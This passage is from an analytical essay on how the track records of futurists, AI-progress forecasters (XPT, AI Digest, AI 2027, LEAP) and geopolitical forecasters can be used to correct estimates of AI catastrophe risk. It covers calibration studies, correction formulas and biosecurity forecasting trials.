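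Even this result is hard to apply to AI risk. It suggests that when a futurist calls an invention 90% likely, about 45% would be more accurate. But a 3% estimate of extinction risk is at the other end of the scale, and *The Year 2000* doesn't show how often events happen when forecasters call them very unlikely.

### Karnofsky and Luu on the futurists

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defends the technology forecasters. He looked for people who had predicted things somewhat like advances in AI, rather than trends such as world population, and who weren't famous for having been right. He chose the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research, a consultancy, collected about a third of their non-fiction, extracted the predictions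 and scored those that looked 30 years or more ahead. Asimov and Clarke got a little under half right, and Heinlein about a third. Karnofsky thought this respectable for casual guesses by novelists, and argued that today's much more careful work on AI should do better.

The blogger Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He reviewed eight forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all had poor records. Five made predictions that were too vague, too few or too far in the future to score, and the other three were right 10% of the time or less. He blames their habit of applying one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they barely know. For comparison, Luu added people he remembered as good predictors, which he admits may have biased the sample.

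| Forecaster | How the reviewer chose them | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke | Famous for fiction (Karnofsky) | 47% |
| Asimov | Famous for fiction (Karnofsky) | 44% |
| Heinlein | Famous for fiction (Karnofsky) | 32% |
| Patrick Dixon | Listed as a futurist (Luu) | 10% |
| Ray Kurzweil | Listed as a futurist (Luu) | 7% |
| Michio Kaku | Listed as a futurist (Luu) | 3% |
| Steve Yegge | Remembered as accurate (Luu) | 50% |
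| Bryan Caplan | Remembered as accurate (Luu) | 100% |

The scores depend heavily on how the reviewer chose the forecasters. Futurists become well known partly by making bold claims, and bold claims usually fail. The economist Caplan got his perfect score mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made wild ones. Scores within Karnofsky's group also depend on which predictions are counted. If one counts only those that Arb rated as difficult, Clarke rises to 58% and Heinlein falls to 6%, with one right out of 17.

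Choosing among one person's predictions matters just as much. An admirer of Kurzweil credited him with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the list behind that claim and put the accuracy at 7%. Karnofsky cites two reviews of predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. In the review of his predictions for 2009, about as many were true as false. In the review of those for 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Other reviews are no more consistent. Karnofsky reports overall accuracy of 76% and 37% for two further studies from Muehlhauser's list.

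Karnofsky and Luu disagree less than it seems about what matters for a correction. Karnofsky thinks past forecasters were probably overconfident, but he rejects the separate claim that they couldn't make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of success. Luu disputes only that rejection. A correction for overconfidence depends on the first claim, where Karnofsky grants most of what the critics need but doesn't quantify the overconfidence. He deliberately didn't ask Arb to score how confident the novelists had been.

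### Famous failures

The philosopher Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have used famous cases to argue that experts can dismiss a technology until just before it arrives. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine", and within a day or so Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%, and in 1942 he supervised the first one. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later the brothers flew. If such errors are typical, experts who now think dangerous AI is unlikely or far off deserve little trust.

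Michael Aird, a researcher who has written on forecasts of catastrophe, replied that these cases are weaker evidence than Ord and Yudkowsky suggest. Rutherford may not have said what he believed, since he had some reason to keep attention away from a possible weapon. A prominent forecast can also change what happens, as Szilard was partly reacting to Rutherford's dismissal. Fermi's estimate may not have been a failure, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

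Aird thinks the choice of cases may matter more than any of these details. He would give the same stories more weight if they had been the first few in a random draw, but he suspects that people remember them because the experts were so wrong. That seems right, but the way cases are collected can also skew the record. A collector who starts from inventions that changed the world and looks back for sceptics will find only forecasts that were too cautious. Albright started from a list of predicted inventions, which has the opposite effect. Such a list can't include inventions that nobody predicted, and every mistake on it is a forecast that was too bold. The cost studies may also be biased in one direction, since a technology that never reached the market has no 2019 price to compare with the forecast.

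Whether a record of technology forecasts suggests raising or lowering an AI risk estimate therefore depends largely on how its cases were chosen. The UN and the US energy office had to publish a figure for every country or fuel they covered, whether or not anything dramatic happened, so their projections are the best of these records for deciding how much to widen a range, provided the analyst puts back the genuine surprises that Shlyakhter left out.

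## The case for errors in predictions of AI progress

Organizers of AI forecasting contests also set their questions in advance, so nobody can fill the record with famous failures afterwards. This record also concerns the technology whose danger the analyst wants to estimate. Many of the forecasters have given probabilities for an AI catastrophe too. The outcomes date from the past few years, when companies were already building the kind of AI that people now worry about. An analyst who borrows errors from physics has to argue that people misjudge AI in much the same way as they misjudge the mass of the electron, and much of that argument is unnecessary when the errors come from AI forecasts.

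Most forecasters in these contests expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. If forecasters consistently underestimate AI progress, an estimate of AI risk may need an upward shift as well as a wider range.

Predictions of human-level AI are the oldest predictions in the subject, but their errors can't yet be measured because the event has not happened. They do show how unstable such predictions are. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked published AI researchers when machines will have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024. If the early answers had been well calibrated, later news should have made the date later about as often as earlier, but the date became earlier all three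 times. The wording of the question mattered even more. When AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, the 2024 answer was 2098, 56 years later than the answer about tasks.

### The XPT forecasts three years on

The best evidence comes from the XPT. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, compares the participants' 2022 forecasts with outcomes on the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Four of the outcomes measured AI progress directly. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute gives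 the probabilities that the participants had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too pessimistic about AI on all four, and the superforecasters were much more so.

These misses look less dramatic as normalised errors. If each figure is the chance the group gave to a result at least that good, and the group's uncertainty followed a normal curve, then the superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad corresponds to an error of 2.0 claimed standard deviations. Their other three errors lie between 0.8 and 1.5, and the experts' errors run from 0.2 to 1.4. By comparison, 50 of the UN's 164 population projections were off by ten or more claimed standard deviations. The typical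 (root-mean-square) error was about 1.5 for the superforecasters and 0.9 for the experts, so on these four questions the superforecasters should have made their ranges about 50% wider, and the experts' ranges were wide enough. The main problem was that the forecasts were centred too low, and an analyst who used this record only to adjust their width would barely change them and would leave that problem uncorrected.

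The climate questions give a further reason to match the record to the subject, because the same participants were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The participants therefore did not underrate new technology in general. If an analyst had pooled all their technology forecasts, these errors would have partly hidden the ones on AI.

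The wider results offer less hope of finding a group whose forecasts need no correction. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute says the formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, but AI test scores fit neither description.

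In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of AI test scores from Hypermind, a forecasting company. He recalls in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the first year's results fell in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions and also exceeded what the experts he talked to had expected. He then registered his own forecasts for the MATH and MMLU tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that Steinhardt and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins.

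This somewhat supports the XPT result, but less than it seems to, because MATH and MMLU appear in both records and part of the apparent repetition is the same surprise counted twice.

### The AI Digest survey

People who follow AI closely did better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the answers of the 421 participants. Of these, 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of that group had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

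| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
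| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, though partly through help and luck. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so respondents who knew about it had much less progress left to predict. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher. Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above what seems to be the highest possible score.

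On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Few of the respondents who explained their reasoning had extended the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at cybersecurity tasks looks dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents predicted 88%, which was too high. Even combined, the models Epoch AI tested had only ever solved 87% of the problems. Tests with a maximum score distort the error record, since a forecast near the maximum can be far too high but only slightly too low.

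The errors were larger outside the tests. Revenue was nearly double the median forecast. Part of the gap came from an outdated starting figure in the question, $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents expected about three times as much public concern as there was.

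Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise the danger level it assigns to its own models in four areas. They put 60% on a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. It dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its system. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with biological weapons.

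This survey gives little support for a general upward shift. It also can't be used to estimate u, because the comparison includes only medians and outcomes, not ranges.

### AI 2027, which expected too much

The clearest overestimate comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over programming early in 2027, speed up AI research and become far more capable than people within the year. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that they accepted a less likely story so that they could include more detail. The scenario therefore describes a single path, with no stated range around it.

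Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each prediction it could measure, it calculated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the scenario, so 50% means half as fast. The overall figure was about 65%. The SWE-bench Verified prediction was one of the worst. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion some months late.

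The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group first averaged within categories, such as tests, revenue and computing power, and then across them. When it weighted every prediction equally, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%, because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group prefers the lower figure because it is more uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about the amount itself. That reason is sensible, but another grader could reasonably have chosen differently.

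By August 2026, the same group had raised its estimate, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) puts reality at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the increase may be because the group dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those for test scores in mid-2025, which had risen more slowly than predicted. The scenario's biggest error was now about public attention, which had not risen in the survey the group used to measure it. The Chinese government also had not merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario predicted it would do by mid-2026.

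Kokotajlo then used the record to correct his own forecast. His method was to write a detailed scenario, measure how fast events were following it, and rescale the remaining timeline to match. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI systems that can replace a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% they would arrive early in 2028. This is the most direct use of an AI error record among these examples, since it applies a group's own errors to the same group's forecast of the same thing. However, the method corrects only the timing. It doesn't show how wide a range to put around the new date, and it is accurate only if the delay so far continues in proportion.

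### Outcomes from 2026

More recent expert forecasts have again mostly been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters. Late in 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score any AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert's forecasts in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* were 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

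Progress appears to be four or five years ahead of schedule by this measure, but the test contained only 15 programming problems, as a reader pointed out beneath the post. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the best earlier models had solved one each. The experts' forecast of 14% is about two problems, so they missed by three. That was still a large miss in years, but a different set of 15 problems might have given a very different result.

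LEAP also asked about the longest tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, which exceeded the public's forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

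The panel's members seem to have noticed that they were underestimating AI progress. In the same survey, 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question first asked nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity ranks at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, who had predicted slower progress in the XPT, raised theirs about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

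### Which way to shift

Shifting estimates upward makes sense only if future errors will run in the same direction as past ones. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the direction of error varied with the forecaster. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a forecaster would have done fairly well by taking what these leaders promised within six months and expecting it in six to eighteen.

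Some individuals overshot by much more. *2025 in AI predictions* compares several public forecasts for that year with what happened. Elon Musk had predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Neither prediction came true, although Musk's is hard to grade because AI abilities are uneven. An upward shift would have made both forecasts worse.

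A forecast's measured error also depends on the tasks used to check it. Two comparisons suggest that the *AI 2027* scenario was about right for tests but much too fast for ordinary work. In the AI Futures Project's own grading, METR's measure for coding tasks had been growing at 1.04 times the pace of a model matched to the scenario. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have overestimated progress on the work that people actually do. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where real tasks are messier than test problems and harder to mark as right or wrong. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than the scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied.

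A risk analyst probably cares more about Naam's kind of measure, because a system that can do harm on its own has to handle messy tasks. But nearly all the scored forecasts are about tests, because tests have clear results. So the record with the most evidence behind it is only indirectly about what the analyst wants to know.

The four XPT results are also weaker evidence than four independent results would be. A group with well-calibrated forecasts would give outcomes like these an average probability of about 50%. If the four outcomes were independent, an average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times, and one as low as the experts' 24.6% about once in 25. But the outcomes were not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five tests in the AI Digest survey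 also tend to move together. If the four XPT outcomes were perfectly correlated, they would amount to a single surprise, with about a one in ten chance for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts.

The truth must lie somewhere in between, so there is a reasonably good case that the superforecasters were miscalibrated about AI and a weak one that the experts were. The later LEAP results strengthen both cases, though they involve the same technology a few years later. An analyst could defend modestly raising a superforecaster's forecast of AI abilities, but would have much less reason to raise an expert's and some reason to lower a company leader's.

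### From ability to harm

All of these errors concern what AI can do. An estimate of catastrophe also depends on what happens once AI can do it:

chance of harm = (chance of the ability × chance of harm with it) + (chance of no ability × chance of harm without it)

A record of AI progress forecasts can help correct the estimated chance that AI will gain the ability. The chances of harm with and without the ability are separate judgements, and forecasters' errors in them may differ in size or run in the opposite direction.

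The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* shows how much the first kind of error can matter. It reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters of the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about solving problems in virology experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

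The two percentages imply a limit on how likely the experts thought the ability was. Someone who puts the risk at 1.5% with the ability and 0.3% overall can't consistently give the ability more than a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. This is only a rough guide, since medians from a group need not fit together as one person's answers should. Once the ability had arrived, the experts' own figures implied a risk of 1.5%, so on this reading an error about the date of a test result had made the risk estimate five times too low.

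That conclusion relies on the 1.5%, and later evidence casts doubt on it. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others also had several language models from mid-2025, some with their biology safety restrictions removed. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

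| Group | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double beginners' success rate at the bench, but it made no measurable difference. This was the reverse of the usual error, such as underestimating how soon AI would match virologists on a test. The superforecasters, who had the worst record on AI test scores, came closest, and the virologists were furthest off. The trial covered one set of tasks and used models that newer ones have since replaced, so it doesn't settle how much AI can help. But shifting these forecasts upward to correct for the XPT errors would have made them worse.

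The forecasters barely changed their estimates of epidemic risk in response to any of this. Parry and colleagues ran their first survey after o3 had matched the virologists, yet the median forecaster put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. Earlier experts had said the chance would be 1.5% if AI had that ability. The comparison is loose, because the samples differed and the newer question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, but it suggests that people revise their risk estimates less than they had said they would. After learning the results of the trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

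Estimates of risk also depend on judgements about precautions, which test scores can't check. The experts in the biological risk study put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. They lowered their estimate to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required firms that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Whether companies and governments will take such steps is partly a political question, and AI forecasters have so far predicted public reactions poorly. Both the AI Digest respondents and the *AI 2027* group expected more public concern about AI than the surveys later found.

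Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how much the risk would change if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. If that judgement is right, a large error about what AI can do leads to a smaller error about harm, and an analyst who applied the whole error to the risk would overcorrect. But no outbreak of this kind has occurred to test that judgement, and the forecasters already disagreed widely about the risk. In the first survey, a quarter of them put it at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more.

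## The case for geopolitical forecasting records

Whether a dangerous AI ability leads to a catastrophe depends partly on what governments, companies and attackers decide to do. Geopolitical forecasters have predicted such decisions for decades, including whether a country will test a nuclear weapon or leave a currency union. Each event happens once or not at all, as an AI catastrophe would, so the forecaster gives a single probability rather than a range. Researchers have scored hundreds of thousands of these probabilities under known rules. No other candidate record contains as many scored judgements about one-off events that depend on human choices.

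This record also covers some of the people whose estimates need correcting. The XPT's superforecasters earned that name by predicting world events, so an analyst who uses the geopolitical record to correct their 0.38% estimate is using the same group's record on a different subject.

Correcting a single probability works differently from widening a range. The usual correction for overconfidence moves probabilities towards 50%, while the correction for underconfidence moves them away from it. For a small risk such as 3%, the first correction raises the estimate and the second lowers it. Studies of geopolitical forecasts have found both kinds of error.

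### Expert Political Judgment

Tetlock began his work in 1984, when American experts were arguing about the future of the Soviet Union. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that neither liberals nor conservatives foresaw Gorbachev's reforms, yet both could explain them afterwards and felt they had been roughly right. He decided to collect experts' probabilities before events happened, and published the results in 2005 in the book *Expert Political Judgment*.

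The project lasted about 20 years and involved 284 experts. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) puts the number of predictions at about 29,000, while *The peculiar blindness of experts* (2019) counts 82,361 probability estimates. The two figures probably describe the same data, because Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment* that participants rated three possible outcomes for each question. A typical question asked whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election.

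When the experts were 85% confident, they were right about 65 to 70% of the time. Most of the questions looked one to five years ahead. Accuracy fell as the questions looked further ahead, though how fast it fell depended on the region, the period and the kind of event. Experts forecasting in their own field were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields, and they had trouble beating a simple rule that assumed past rates would continue.

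An expert who says 85% when 68% would be right does not necessarily say 3% when the truth is higher, because the overconfidence may not be symmetrical. According to a summary of the book by CXO Advisory, an investment-research firm, the experts gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and they overpredicted rare events. If so, their estimates needed to be corrected downward for the kind of event that most resembles a catastrophe.

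### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's experts had little training in probability and got no quick feedback on their accuracy. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a forecasting tournament that let his team, the Good Judgment Project, test how much training and feedback would help. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of the project's data, with 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions.

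Forecasters' confidence exceeded their accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and by 1 point among those who were trained and worked in teams. An hour of training halved overconfidence over the following year. The most confident forecasts were more overconfident than average, since events that forecasters called 95% likely happened about 85% of the time. Still, if the XPT's superforecasters are as well calibrated about AI as these forecasters were about world politics, their estimates need much less correction than a record of energy or population forecasts would imply.

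The main difficulty is the time horizon. Tetlock says most of the tournament's questions looked 12 months ahead or less, and the longest looked 18 to 24 months ahead. Participants could also revise their answers as news came in, and Moore and colleagues found that accuracy improved as they revised them. The subject of a forecast also matters, since the superforecasters badly underestimated how much AI would progress on tests within three years of the XPT.

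### Probabilities that were not extreme enough

The Good Judgment Project won its forecasting tournament partly by making its combined forecasts more confident. Suppose five advisers each put the chance of an event at 70%, and each relies on different evidence, such as satellite pictures or an informant. Together they know more than any one of them, so the combined probability should be higher than 70%. The project's statisticians turned 70% into roughly 85%, although Tetlock admits that this kind of adjustment sometimes failed badly. The adjustment would be harder to justify for the XPT medians, because the participants had spent months sharing their evidence and arguments.

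Professional intelligence analysts were underconfident even before anyone combined their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts in the Middle East and Africa division of a Canadian government intelligence unit. The analysts made the forecasts between 2005 and 2011, looking up to about a year ahead. 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. They explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study.

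To correct the underconfidence, Mandel and Barnes used this formula, where *f* is the original probability and *a* sets the strength of the correction:

corrected probability = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

When *a* is above 1, the formula pushes probabilities away from 50%. The best value for the Canadian forecasts was 2.2, which turns 70% into 87%. This adjustment reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2, but Mandel and Barnes tested it on the same forecasts they used to choose *a*.

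The formula turns the AI experts' 3% for extinction by 2100 into 0.05%. But *a* can also be below 1, which moves probabilities towards 50%. A value of about 0.4 would turn the Tetlock experts' 85% into 68%, and 3% into about 19%. Extending two studies of geopolitical forecasting to AI in this way would therefore give answers hundreds of times apart.

Neither extension is safe. Mandel and Barnes's figures imply that either about 40% or about 60% of the events in their data happened, so the formula fits common events. The unit's lowest probability above zero was 10%, and the simplified correction Mandel and Barnes proposed for everyday use turned 10% into zero. That may work for coups and elections, but an analyst who did the same to a 10% risk of catastrophe would disregard it. Mandel and Barnes advise other intelligence organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction.

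### Why the analysts and the officials differed

The underconfidence in the Canadian result was greater on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. This counts against the explanation that the questions were easy, although Mandel and Barnes remark in Policy Options that it is difficult to be overconfident when you are correct most of the time. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". It again found underconfidence, and it found no sign that easy topics were the main reason for the analysts' accuracy.

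*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found overconfidence among 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they called 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they called 10% likely were true 32% of the time. About two thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to everything. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved scores from 0.291 to 0.274 (lower is better), which is still worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%.

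The two groups worked under different conditions. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions each, mostly about present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. He describes the results as a measure of intuition. The Canadian analysts wrote reports for senior officials, consulted colleagues and had to defend each forecast to a manager. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this accountability made the analysts cautious.

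The working conditions may therefore matter more than the subject. XPT participants deliberated for months, which makes them more like the analysts, but no manager will ever hold them accountable for their answers about 2100. Other studies of professionals are also inconclusive. Friedman cites an analysis of 199 American intelligence judgements on nuclear proliferation, which were quite overconfident at first but later improved. He also cites an analysis of 99 American forecasts, which were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

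### Forecasts 25 years ahead

None of these studies covers forecasts decades ahead. The best evidence comes from a side project of *Expert Political Judgment*, whose 25-year forecasts could all be scored by 2022. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts from 1988 and 1997 with what happened over the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

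In 1988, 13 people forecast which of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare and test nuclear weapons. Four of the 13 had spent a good part of their careers on nuclear weapons. In 1997, 34 people, including 11 nuclear specialists, made the same forecasts for a similar list of 21. They also answered 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions would break away, and nine of them were specialists in that subject. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

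The table gives average *Brier scores*. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast has a score of 0.

| Subject and years ahead | Events that happened | Specialists | Generalists | Always forecasting no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
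| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Accuracy declined over longer forecasting periods, but even at 25 years both groups beat the assumption that nothing would change. They also beat a formula that gave every country the same probability, based on how often such events actually went on to happen.

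The specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than the generalists did. In 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired the weapons and 9% to the rest, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists also raised fewer false alarms. When they gave an event a probability above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. On borders, the specialists had no advantage, and the false alarm rates were 24% and 27%.

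The forecasters' probabilities were typically within about 5 percentage points of the actual frequencies, much closer than the Canadian analysts' had been. This is weaker evidence than it seems for making only small corrections to long-range estimates, because a forecaster can look well calibrated by giving many correct zeros. Zeros made up 65% of all the answers, mostly for countries where nothing happened.

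The errors were no more consistent in direction than those in the energy forecasts. In 25-year forecasts, the participants overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by an average of 6 percentage points and underestimated border changes by 3. An analyst using this study to correct an AI estimate would lower it based on the nuclear forecasts but raise it based on the border forecasts.

### Why specialists won on only one subject

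The journal invited three scholars of world politics to comment. Daniel Treisman argued that expertise helps when events have causes regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. Nuclear weapons fit this description because a country needs particular technology and motives to build them, whereas borders change for many local reasons. Etel Solingen suggested that the generalists relied too much on the theory that threatened states will arm themselves if they can.

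Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues found some support for Solingen's idea in their reply, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. The generalists gave Japan and South Korea each a 10% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons within 25 years, twice the specialists' figure, and gave Taiwan 7% against the specialists' 1%. But the specialists gave Iran a higher chance, 52% against the generalists' 46%, and Iran did not declare a nuclear weapon.

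Poast's simpler explanation, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, is that outsiders underestimate how hard it is to build a bomb. He also questioned whether plain yes-or-no forecasts are the right thing to score. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to war and instability if NATO dissolved. NATO expanded instead, so Poast thinks it unfair to count the prediction as a failure.

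A forecast of AI catastrophe has elements in common with forecasts about both the bomb and borders. Building a dangerous system has technical requirements that specialists may understand better, as with the bomb. People and governments could then respond in many ways, as with borders, and the study gives no reason to trust specialists more on that part. Poast's objection also applies, because someone may estimate a high risk if governments do nothing, and a later law could make that person look wrong.

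### How risk adds up over time

Long-range forecasts need to agree with one another as well as with events. Someone who sees a certain risk each year should see a larger one over a century, and the size of the increase follows from a formula:

chance over T years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)ᵀ

If the risk of disaster is 1% a year, the chance of getting through one year safely is 99%. The chance of getting through 100 years is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one disaster is 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common mistakes. Some people add the yearly risks and get 100%, which is too high, while others use the yearly 1% for the whole century, which is far too low.

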